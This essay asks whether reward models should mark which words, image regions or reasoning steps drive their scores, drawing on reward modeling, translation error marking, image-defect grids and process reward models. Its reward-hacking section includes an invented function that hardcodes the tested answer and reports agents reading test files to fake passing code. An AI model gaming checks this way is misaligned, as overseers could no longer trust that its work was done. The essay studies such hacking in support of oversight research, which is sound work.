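# Should reward models be required to show which parts of an output drive their scores?

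## Reward models, reward hacking and judgments that point to a place

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. Developers use the scores to train language models to give high-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Most reward models return a single number. Some also mark the words, image regions or reasoning steps that count against an output, and a score with such marks is a localized judgment. Whether developers should have to supply marks depends on how useful they are. They might help people notice when a model earns a high score without doing the task, or they might only add a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the score was produced.

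### From comparisons to a score

People struggle to score an answer's quality, but they can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, so reward models mostly learn from comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a landmark case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so the data was quite noisy.

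The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with a component that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To train it they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

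If two answers have equal scores, the reward model assigns each a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human choice. This loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

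The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. This applies to most reward models in use, since the pairwise method still dominates current practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

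Next comes the policy, which is the model that the developers want to improve. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the one it started as, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Developers charge that price because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough can end up exploiting the imperfections.

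### What the number leaves out

Most of the reasons behind a preference never reach the reward model, because standard preference data records only which of two answers an annotator chose, a single bit of information. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, also asked annotators to highlight the passages they liked and disliked and to tick reasons. This raised the time per pair of answers from 419 to 455 seconds, or 9%. So collecting reasons adds little time, at least when the comparison already requires careful reading.

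Training loses more information because a reward model has to reduce many qualities to one number. If most of the preferred answers in its data happen to be detailed or polite, it may reward detail and politeness where neither matters, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The standard architecture also reads the score from the final token of the answer (a token is a word or part of a word) and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Those outputs might have shown something about individual sentences.

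Reward model scores can change for reasons unrelated to whether an answer is correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the state of the art, on questions with known answers. When a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" was added before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A developer who saw only the low score could not have known whether a hedge or a mistake had caused it.

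From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's production models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this signal tended to favour outputs with creature words over outputs for the same task without them. Staff measured the rise in November 2025 but took months to find the cause, which they did by comparing outputs with and without the words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training.

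### Reward hacking, with an example

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy, the reward used in training, unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. If every stochastic policy is allowed, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, meaning it treats every outcome alike, though less trivial cases exist when the set of policies is finite. A developer therefore can't expect to write a useful reward that is impossible to hack, so somebody has to watch for hacking.

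Human approval is itself a proxy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) cautioned that a model can satisfy its raters without satisfying what people care about. In programming, "passing unit tests are proxies for working code," writes Rogero (2026) in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The review finds no mitigation yet robust to rapidly improving models.

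Here is an invented example. A developer asks for a function that counts the days between two dates, and rewards any answer that passes a test. The test tries one pair of dates. The policy submits this:

```python
def days_between(start, end):
    # Dates are strings in the form YYYY-MM-DD.
    if (start, end) == ("2024-03-01", "2025-03-01"):
        return 365
    return 0
```

Real agents also write code that passes its tests without computing anything. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes agents that open the file of test cases and write code to return the expected outputs. Whether the model understood that this was unwelcome makes no difference to the measurement. In an evaluation, NIST, the US standards agency, judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent.

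Suppose the developer now adds a reward model that reads the code and grades it 2 out of 10. The developer could receive that judgment in several forms.

| Form | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare score | 2 out of 10 |
| Marked passage | 2 out of 10, with the `if` line and the `return 365` below it highlighted |
| Marked step | 2 out of 10, with a mark on "write a branch that returns the expected answer" in the agent's log of its work |
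| Written critique | 2 out of 10, with the comment "Returns a stored answer for the tested dates and 0 for all others" |

Different kinds of model produce these four forms of judgment. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish models that output only a score from generative reward models, which write a critique before the verdict. They also distinguish models that score a whole solution from process reward models, which score each step. Critique models describe flaws in another model's output, with or without a score. A judge model is a language or vision-language model that a developer prompts or trains to evaluate outputs, and it can produce any of the four forms.

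The marks in the table all point to something that lowered the score, but the goblins raised it. A reward model that marked only flaws would have had nothing to mark in those outputs. To catch a case like that, a rule about "the parts that drive the score" would have to cover parts that raise the score as well as parts that lower it.

### Accurate, faithful, helpful

A mark is accurate if the marked place contains a flaw. It is faithful if the marked place caused the score. It is helpful if a person makes better decisions with it than they would have without it. A mark can easily have one of these properties without the others, so "a good explanation" shouldn't be treated as a single property.

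A mark can be accurate about the reward model even when it is wrong about the code. Suppose the reward model has somehow learned to penalise comments, and it marks the harmless comment about date formats, which did lower the grade. A developer who sees that mark can repair the reward model.

A reward model could also mark the `if` line, where the flaw is, but give a low grade only because the function is short. Adding twenty lines of code that does nothing would raise the grade to 8, even with the special case still there. The mark is accurate, and it still helps the developer spot the special case and reject the answer. But it isn't faithful, because the marked line didn't cause the low grade, and a policy trained on these grades will learn to write longer code and keep the special case.

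In another case, the `if` line is flawed, caused the low grade, and is marked, but the developer has passed the review to a colleague who has never seen the test file. The colleague assumes the line handles a known edge case and approves the code. The mark was accurate and faithful, but it didn't help the colleague catch the flaw.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to see, because an unfaithful mark can look perfect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, regardless of what produced the output. They argue that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people don't know how the model reached its result, and if they did, they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. In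 their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust the punctuation highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect the system's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view and requires that any check be able to refute the explanation, for instance by changing what the explanation cites and seeing whether the result changes.

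In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call faithfulness largely irrelevant to people who decide with an AI's advice. They argue that such people need a way to verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze provides one, since anyone can trace it, and so does the mark on the `if` line for a developer who thinks to try another pair of dates. Fok and Weld limit the claim to individual decisions and allow that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging a model. That seems right, so whether a requirement should demand faithfulness depends on its purpose. Faithfulness isn't needed to check one piece of code, but it is needed to check what a reward model will teach a policy over a whole training run.

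### Marks beside the score and marks that make the score

"Required to localize" can mean two things. A developer could leave the reward model unchanged and add a component that highlights the `if` line. Such highlights are accompanying marks, and deleting this one would leave the grade at 2. The developer could instead calculate the grade from the marks by a fixed rule, such as ten points minus eight for each serious flaw. These are score-determining marks, and deleting the only one would raise the grade to 10.

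Both arrangements differ from using marks in training. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) presents a reward model for grammar correction that learns from marked errors. The marking component is removed when the model is put into use, so the model returns a score without showing where the errors are.

Score-determining marks don't fully resolve the worry about faithfulness, even though the score provably follows from them. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg examined similar systems, in which a selector highlights part of a text and a predictor classifies the text from the highlighted words alone. The selector can encode its own decision in the pattern of highlights, for example by highlighting the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. To test whether the patterns carried such information,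 they trained a separate classifier to guess the system's decision from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for one method and 54% for another. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design stopped them from doing so.

They describe a second failure that also applies to the dates example. A selector can base its decision on one part of the text, then highlight another part that will lead the predictor to the same result. Similarly, a reward model that penalises short functions could place an eight-point mark on the `if` line. The subtraction would be correct, but the developer would still be wrong about what the model penalises.

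### The case for a requirement and the case against

One argument for a requirement is that it would make reward models easier to check. Someone given only a score must either accept it or redo the evaluation from scratch. A mark on the part of the output that drove the score narrows the search to a line or a step. It can also be shown to be wrong, which is hard to do with a number on an arbitrary scale. With ten thousand marks, a developer can notice that the reward model keeps penalising comments, or never marks a stored answer, before the policy learns to exploit this. Developers may not provide marks voluntarily, because training works with the score alone.

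Opponents can accept all this and still doubt that a rule would achieve it. The easiest way to comply is to add a separate component that highlights whatever reviewers tend to find objectionable. Its marks would look right and reviewers would relax, but the policy would still be trained on a score that nobody understood any better. A rule could prevent this by requiring that the marks determine the score, but many faults have no location. If a function never checks for invalid dates, no particular line contains the fault, so the scoring rule must either ignore it or assign it to an arbitrary line. And once marks set the reward, training pushes the policy to avoid them, which it may do by hiding a special case better rather than by writing a function that counts days.

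## Marking passages of text and regions of images

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have calculated scores from marks for years, so they have already had to deal with faults that have no location. In their main method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained evaluators highlight each error in a translation, assign it a category such as terminology or style, and rate it major or minor. A major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read. A minor error is a clumsy word or a slip of grammar. A formula then gives the score:

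$$\text{score} = -5 \times (\text{major errors}) - 1 \times (\text{minor errors})$$

A translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7. These are score-determining marks, so anyone who has them can recompute the score.

### What the formula misses

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper method in which evaluators mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then give the translation an overall rating from 0 to 100. The tutorial for evaluators contains exercises with recommended ratings, which sometimes differ from the scores the formula gives. In the first three rows below, the German original means "The dog ran outside."

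| Translation | Marks | Score by the formula | Recommended rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog walked outside. | "walked", minor | −1 | 80 |
| The dog stayed inside. | "stayed inside", major | −5 | 20 |
| The walked outside. | a "missing" tag, major | −5 | 5 |
| A sentence with no wrong word that reads unnaturally | none | 0 | about 70 |

The third translation leaves out the dog, so evaluators have no wrong word to highlight. Kocmi and colleagues therefore put a "missing" tag at the end of every translation, which evaluators mark when something is left out. This gives the omission a location but doesn't show what is missing. The last row is harder to fix because the sentence contains no particular error. The formula therefore gives it a perfect 0 and ranks it above "The dog walked outside", while the tutorial ranks it below.

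The formula also gives longer texts lower scores when errors are equally frequent. A text with two major errors scores −10, and the same text pasted in twice scores −20, although its quality hasn't changed. The formula can also count one mistake twice. One system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with the verb for entering data. That verb takes a different auxiliary, so the evaluator marked both the verb and the auxiliary as errors.

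Kocmi and colleagues tested how much this matters on English texts that twelve translation systems and one human translator had put into German. Eight bilingual evaluators and, separately, ten professional translators marked up each translation and gave it an overall rating. The researchers used the formula to calculate a second score from the same marks. They then compared the ratings and formula scores with an independent MQM evaluation by experts, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two sets of scores rank the translations identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The bilingual evaluators' ratings had a correlation of 0.227 with the expert evaluation, and their formula scores had 0.170. For the professional translators, the correlations were 0.250 and 0.236.

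The comparison should have favoured the formula, because the experts' scores came from the same formula. The weights don't seem to be the problem either, since the ratio that best reproduced the evaluators' own ratings was 4.8 to 1. More likely, the evaluators left some problems unmarked. The second group marked about twice as many errors per segment as the first, 1.00 against 0.45, and lost much less accuracy by relying on marks alone. Two groups are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that scores are somewhat less accurate when marks determine them, and that thorough marking reduces the loss.

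Marking still seems to have helped the ratings. Evaluators could see their own marks when they gave their ratings, and these ratings agreed with the experts more closely than those from an earlier campaign without marking, where agreement was 0.209.

A check on the evaluators' attention gives an argument for the other side. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Evaluators gave the damaged version a lower rating 86% of the time but marked the nonsense only 56% of the time. So in at least 30% of cases, they gave a lower rating without marking the nonsense. Someone who read those marks as an explanation of the rating would have missed the main fault. Evaluators using MQM, who could lower a score only by marking something, marked the nonsense 76% of the time. They were also more experienced,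 so the formula may not explain the whole difference, but people plausibly mark more carefully when the marks affect the score.

Uncertainty is easier to add up across an answer than quality is. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to estimate how uncertain a language model is about each claim in its answer. A weighted average of these estimates correlated at 0.839 with the reference uncertainty for the whole answer. But the small model also sets the weights separately for each answer, so a reader would need the weights, as well as the marked claims and their values, to recompute the total.

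### Language models as annotators

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways a language model can mark errors in a text. The model can repeat the text with tags around the errors, copy out the erroneous words, or give their positions. Tagging worked most consistently. Copying uses fewer tokens, but a word such as "the" may appear several times in the text, so the copy alone may not show which one is wrong. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, address this by training Google's GemSpanEval to copy some of the surrounding text as well.

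Checking such marks requires reference marks from people, and people disagree about where the errors are. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM evaluators to repeat their work two months later, only 29.3% of the errors overlapped with errors the same person had marked before. Evaluators also differ in thoroughness. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares the marks of highly skilled translators with those from the annual WMT translation contest. The translators' marks covered 90% of the errors marked in the contest, while the contest's marks covered only 21% of theirs. If a model finds an error that the contest evaluators missed, a comparison with their marks will count it as a false alarm.

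The usual measures are precision, the share of a judge's marks that match a reference mark, and recall, the share of reference marks that the judge finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists marked errors in each of 600 Russian translations. Measured against the other two, the third linguist had an F1 of 45.5 out of 100. GPT-5.4, with short instructions and two worked examples, reached 48.7. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 52.1 when it merged its own marks with those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Language models now match an expert's marks about as well as another expert does, at least for this language pair. Marking 10,000 translations costs about $85 with GPT-5.4 and $48,920 with a professional linguist.

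The merged system and GPT-5.4 did worse than the third linguist on scores calculated from their marks. Popov and colleagues calculated a score from each judge's marks, with almost the same formula as MQM, and checked which of two translations scored higher. The third linguist agreed with the references on 75.3% of pairs, the merged system on 69.3% and GPT-5.4 on 67.0%. Part of the gap may arise because the linguists saw both translations together, though showing GPT-5.4 both raised its agreement only to 68.3%. On separate ratings of accuracy and fluency, which did not come from the formula, the merged system did at least as well as the linguist.

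More accurate marks don't guarantee a more accurate calculated score, either. Popov and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions with GPT-5.2. The set that produced the best marks, with an F1 of 39.3, picked the better translation 56.7% of the time, the second-worst result. Another set picked it 63.0% of the time with an F1 of 31.4. The test used 300 pairs, so part of this six-point gap could be due to chance. Still, a developer who wanted good marks and good scores would have to test for both.

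These figures measure only how many marks match somebody else's, not how many are right. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues examined both agreement and correctness, using models that are now old. The models marked propaganda techniques in news articles, errors in translations, and errors in short texts generated from data such as weather forecasts. The table gives the best model's F1 against human marks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

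| Task | Same place and same category | Same place, any category |
|---|---|---|
| Texts generated from data | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Translations | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Propaganda | 0.14 | 0.34 |

On the first task, the best models agreed with crowdworkers about as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other, even though the figures look poor. Kasner and colleagues then read a sample of marks from that task and judged 52 of 108 model marks and 49 of 108 human marks fully correct. The model sample included equal numbers of each error type, so it overrepresents rare types and doesn't measure accuracy in ordinary use. Across this task and the propaganda task, the correct model marks overlapped with human marks by 51%, or by 24% if the category also had to match. Models were probably often right where people had left text unmarked or put it in another category, so low agreement with human marks is weak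 evidence that a model's marks are wrong. But on this evidence, a reader who trusted every mark from either source would have been misled about half the time.

Models also tend to mark too much. In the translation task, professional translators left 66% of the texts unmarked, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking left 50% unmarked and Llama 3.3 only 6%. *In the Blind* (2026) evaluates xCOMET, a specialised translation judge, on 542 documents. xCOMET found 45.8% of the errors that people had marked, but only 19.8% of its marks fell on one of those errors. In all seven language pairs, xCOMET tended to mark fewer minor errors where people had marked more errors, so counting its minor marks would tend to rank worse translations as better.

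When marked errors determine the score, the severity assigned to each error matters as much as its location. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) reports that human evaluators marked about 9,000 major and 15,500 minor errors in a set of translations, while Llama 3.3 marked 18,900 major and 18,700 minor errors in the same set. Under the MQM formula, the human marks deduct 60,500 points and the model's marks deduct 113,200. The paper's remedy is to sample 256 sets of the model's marks and keep the set that agrees best with the others. One version reduces the model's penalty to about 85,600 points.

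### From heatmaps to a grid

With images, developers must also choose the shape of a mark. An influential early design came from *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023). Annotators looked at 18,000 generated images and clicked on places that looked implausible or contradicted the prompt. Each click covered a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. Averaging the discs of three annotators gave a heatmap, with the highest values where all three had clicked. The annotators also clicked any word in the prompt that the image had left out or got wrong. This is a useful way to locate omissions, since an object missing from the image can't be marked there.

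The model that Liang and colleagues trained on these annotations processes the image and the prompt together, then sends the result to separate components that produce the heatmaps and the scores. The scoring component never receives the heatmap, so the heatmaps accompany the scores but do not determine them.

Later designs mark defects with boxes or grid cells. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (2026) describes a system that draws a box around each defect and gives its type, a reason and its importance. The system also turns the boxes into a reward for training image generators. *VIEScore2* (Du, Ku and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and has a vision-language model list the defective cells as text. For example, "r5: 8,9!" means that columns 8 and 9 of row 5 contain a defect.

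In the training data, the exclamation mark shows how strongly the human annotations covered a cell, so a small flaw that every annotator clicked would get one. The mark is easy to misread because the instructions given to the model describe it as a sign of a severe problem.

A grid also loses detail. When Du and colleagues converted human annotations to a 16 by 16 grid, 6.4% of the annotated images lost all their marks because the defects were too small to fill a cell. A 32 by 32 grid reduced this to 1.5%, but the longest lists of cells became about four times as long. The model trained on the finer grid was also less accurate.

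VIEScore2 works in three steps:

1. The model receives the prompt, the generated image and any source or reference images, such as the original photo in an editing task.
2. In a single response, it writes one or two scores from 0 to 10 and then the list of defective cells. If the instructions ask for two scores, one covers visual quality and the other covers how well the image matches the prompt.
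3. A parser, which is a program with fixed rules and no learned parts, turns this output into sentences. It joins neighbouring cells into regions, describes up to three of the largest for each type of defect, and calls a score low, moderate or high.

### How VIEScore2 learns to mark

Du and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, and first trained it to imitate about 38,000 examples. Some of these had only scores, some only marked defects, and some both. The researchers then used reinforcement learning. The model writes four responses to the same input, a program rewards each one, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

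$$r = r_{\text{dice}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{score}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

The first term measures how well the marked cells overlap with the human annotation. The second is 1 minus a tenth of the error in the predicted score, so it is 0.8 when the prediction is 6 and people gave 4. The third is 1 if a program can read the response and 0 otherwise.

The overlap term is a weighted version of the Dice coefficient. Cells with strong annotation coverage count double when the model finds or misses them, and a false alarm always counts once:

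$$r_{\text{dice}} = \frac{2 \times \text{found}}{2 \times \text{found} + \text{missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Suppose the true defect covers four cells, one of which counts double. The model marks three cells: the double one, one of the others, and one clean cell. It has found 3 units of defect, missed 2, and wrongly marked 1. The reward is (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 2 + 1), or 0.67.

Researchers often report a stricter measure, intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of cells marked in both grids by the number marked in at least one. Here two cells are marked in both grids and five in at least one, so the IoU is 0.40. Without the double weight, the Dice coefficient would be 0.57. This unweighted version is the same as F1, so image and text researchers largely use the same measure. The 2025 WMT contest applied F1 to characters instead of cells, and *Automatic Labelling of Speech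 Translation Errors* (2026) explains that a mark in the right place with the wrong severity earned half credit.

If the response in this example can be read and its score is off by two points, the total reward is 0.67 + 0.24 + 0.10, or 1.01 out of a possible 1.40. No part of the reward compares the score with the grid, so a response with a perfect score and a completely wrong grid still earns 0.40.

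### How accurate the grids are

Du and colleagues compared VIEScore2 with other judges on six collections of images, and the table gives the average IoU on four of them. RichHF contains the images and annotations from Rich Human Feedback. VIEScore2 and the 2023 heatmap model were both trained on RichHF data, but VIEScore2 had no training data from the other three collections.

| Judge | RichHF | SynthScars | HAD | AbHuman |
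|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIEScore2 | 0.299 | 0.234 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Heatmap model from 2023 | 0.285 | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.142 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.156 | 0.186 | 0.211 | 0.217 |

On RichHF, VIEScore2 is well ahead of the two general-purpose models but barely ahead of the heatmap model. On HAD and AbHuman, GPT-5.6 Sol does slightly better without any special training. All the figures are low. If a judge and an annotator each mark ten cells, an IoU of 0.30 means they have fewer than five in common. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among annotators, but it is hard to say how much because Du and colleagues don't report how well two people's grids would overlap.

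On RichHF, VIEScore2 locates visual artifacts much better (F1 of 0.493) than content that contradicts the prompt (0.198). This is consistent with the difficulty of marking omissions in translations. When the prompt asks for something that isn't in the image, an annotator has to choose a somewhat arbitrary place to click.

The model makes more serious errors on clean images. Du and colleagues tested it on 115 synthetic images from the PAL4VST collection, all of which annotators had judged free of defects. Before reinforcement learning, the model marked at least one defect in 63 of them, and afterwards in 85. In one image with no annotated defects, it marked 176 of the 256 cells. The model marked nothing in 100 clean images from another collection, COCO, but these are ordinary photographs, and its training data included more than 2,000 similar ones with empty grids. It may have learned to recognise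 photographs rather than the absence of defects. A reviewer who checks generated images would get results like those on PAL4VST, and would often see marks on images that people consider fine.

VIEScore2's overall scores are better than its grids might suggest. Their rank correlation with human ratings is 0.601, against 0.491 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.437 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a reward model often has to choose between two outputs for the same prompt, and VIEScore2 does this poorly. It agreed with the experts' preference on 57.4% of 1,000 pairs of generated images and 54.7% of 1,000 pairs of edited images, where guessing would give 50%. It gave equal scores to nearly half the pairs, and each of these ties counted as half right. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller OpenAI model, agreed with the experts about 61% of the time on both sets.

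### Whether the score depends on the grid

For an image of a king playing with his servants, the parser described visual quality as "low (4/10), driven by extensive visual artifacts in the center". Du and colleagues call such explanations faithful to the structured predictions by construction, which is true in the limited sense that the parser reports only the score and cells that the model wrote. But the words "driven by" come from a template, and the parser has no information about what lowered the score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify the causes of defects or check that the predictions are correct.

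A stronger reason for doubt is that VIEScore2 writes its scores before it lists the defective cells. A language model generates text in order, so the list can't have influenced the scores. Both may still come from the same internal processing of the image, in which case the marked region could have lowered the scores. Human evaluators in Error Span Annotation mark the errors first, then rate the translation with their marks in view. Reversing the order of VIEScore2's output would allow the list to influence the scores but wouldn't guarantee it.

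The training results also suggest that the score and the marked cells are only loosely connected. When Du and colleagues rewarded the model for overlap alone, the average IoU rose from 0.296 to 0.320, but the correlation of the overall score with human ratings barely changed (0.596 to 0.601). With the full reward, IoU reached 0.324 and the correlation for visual quality fell from 0.580 to 0.558. If the score depended closely on the cells, marking them more accurately should have improved the score more. This evidence is indirect, because a model could get better at outlining a defect without changing how severe it rates the defect.

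In another of the paper's failure cases, VIEScore2 gave an image 9 out of 10 for visual quality while marking defects in a central eight-by-eight block of cells. The parser reported both. Du and colleagues' experiments don't include a more direct test of whether the marked cells drive the score. Such a test would repair those cells and check whether the score rises, then alter some unmarked cells for comparison.

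## Scoring reasoning and agent actions step by step

A worked solution already has steps that a judge can mark, unlike an image, which a grid divides arbitrarily. A process reward model scores each step. Training models on feedback about steps is known as process supervision, and it grew out of work on mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared it with feedback on final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels that researchers still use. Feedback on the answer alone also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

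### The first error

Developers often split a solution into steps at its blank lines. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this too. Its model reads the solution from the start and gives a probability of error at each blank line. How much text each score covers therefore depends on how the policy lays out its solution. A paragraph with three claims gets one score, so a reader can't tell from the score which claim is wrong.

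Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which gives 5,050, and the policy writes:

1. There are 99 whole numbers from 1 to 100.
2. Their average is 50.5.
3. The total is 99 × 50.5 = 4,999.5.

Step 1 is wrong, because there are 100 numbers. Step 3 is harder to classify. Its multiplication is right and its result follows from the earlier steps, but the result is false. Later steps inherit the first error in this way, so Jia and colleagues regard the correctness of each later step as ill-defined and label prefixes instead. A prefix is the problem plus the first few steps of the solution. It is correct if none of those steps contains a logical error, so the first error is the step at which prefixes stop being correct. In the example, every prefix from step 1 onwards is incorrect, whatever steps the policy adds.

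First-error detection means naming that step, or reporting that there isn't one. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, show how step scores lead to an answer. If $c_t$ is the model's probability that step $t$ is correct, then

$$P(\text{first error at step } j) = (1 - c_j) \prod_{t<j} c_t$$

If the three steps of a solution have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 of being correct, the chance that the first error occurs at step 1 is 5%, at step 2 9.5% and at step 3 68.4%. The chance that the solution has no errors is 17.1%.

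A first-error mark gives no information about later steps. A second, unrelated mistake in step 8 would stay unmarked, and a developer who fixes the first error would have to run the judge again to find it.

### A correct step or a promising one

A step score can also measure a solution's expected success from that step onward. Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate labels by sampling. They cut a solution off after a step, have a language model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that researchers use the name "process reward model" for both kinds of model, so readers can't tell from the name what the scores mean.

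The two kinds of score can point to different steps. Here is another solution to the same problem, with invented percentages.

| Step | First-error label | Continuations that reach 5,050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 99 whole numbers from 1 to 100. | Wrong | 90% |
| 2. Add the numbers in order, keeping a running total. | Not judged | 40% |
| 3. The total is 5,050. | Not judged | 100% |

The error in step 1 does little harm, because most continuations use the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which needs only the last number. Step 2 describes a valid method, but it takes 99 additions, any of which could go wrong. A model that scores correctness marks step 1 as wrong, while a model that scores expected success gives its lowest score to step 2.

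An overseer who read the percentages as judgments of correctness would accept the false count in step 1 and wrongly think that adding the numbers in order was a mistake. Someone who instead read the mark on step 1 as a forecast would expect the answer to be wrong, although it is right.

Jia and colleagues note that expected success also depends on which model finishes the solutions. A stronger model might do all 99 additions correctly, which would raise step 2's score to nearly 100% even though its text hadn't changed.

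Wrong steps often lead to right answers, at least on hard cases. For *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), annotators checked every step of 437 chains of reasoning against the passages that the reasoning was about. Of the chains with at least one step that the passages didn't support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This isn't a general rate, because Pham and colleagues chose chains on which model judges had disagreed, but it is high enough that a rule requiring step scores would have to specify which kind of score it required.

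### How often models find the first error

ProcessBench is a standard test of first-error detection. It contains model-written solutions to problems from four collections, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). Unlike the F1 score used for marked passages, its F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions in which a model identifies the first wrong step with the share of correct solutions in which it finds no error, and a model that never reports an error scores 0.

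Jia and colleagues trained a process reward model using only the correctness of final answers. This label doesn't show which step failed, so they assumed that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. They combined the steps' error probabilities into one figure, giving more weight to higher probabilities. For example, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 combine to 0.52, compared with a plain average of 0.37. They then trained the model so that the combined figure predicts whether the final answer is right.

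A simpler version, which took the highest probability, failed because the model could learn to judge everything at the last prefix, which contains the whole solution. It soon gave the same trivial value to every earlier step. It still produced a score for each step, so it would have satisfied a rule that required only step scores.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model without labels. They put a plus or minus sign after each step to mark it right or wrong, and measured the probability a language model assigned to the signs. They did this for many solutions at once, because models judge better when they can compare them. They trained the reward model to choose the error positions that made the signs most probable.

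| Model | Source of the training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Final answers | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| Same base model, trained by Jia and colleagues for comparison | Sampled continuations | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | None | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
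| Same base model as a judge, without the extra training | None | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |

The first two rows are a fair comparison, since both models started from the same base and learned from the same solutions. Training on expected success gave an average F1 of 27.8, against 40.2 for the weakest-step method. This is consistent with the concern that expected success is a poor guide to where the error is. Jia and colleagues chose a setting of their method on the MATH problems, which may slightly inflate its score in that column. The third model is larger and had different training data, so its lead on the hard problems doesn't show that learning without labels is better.

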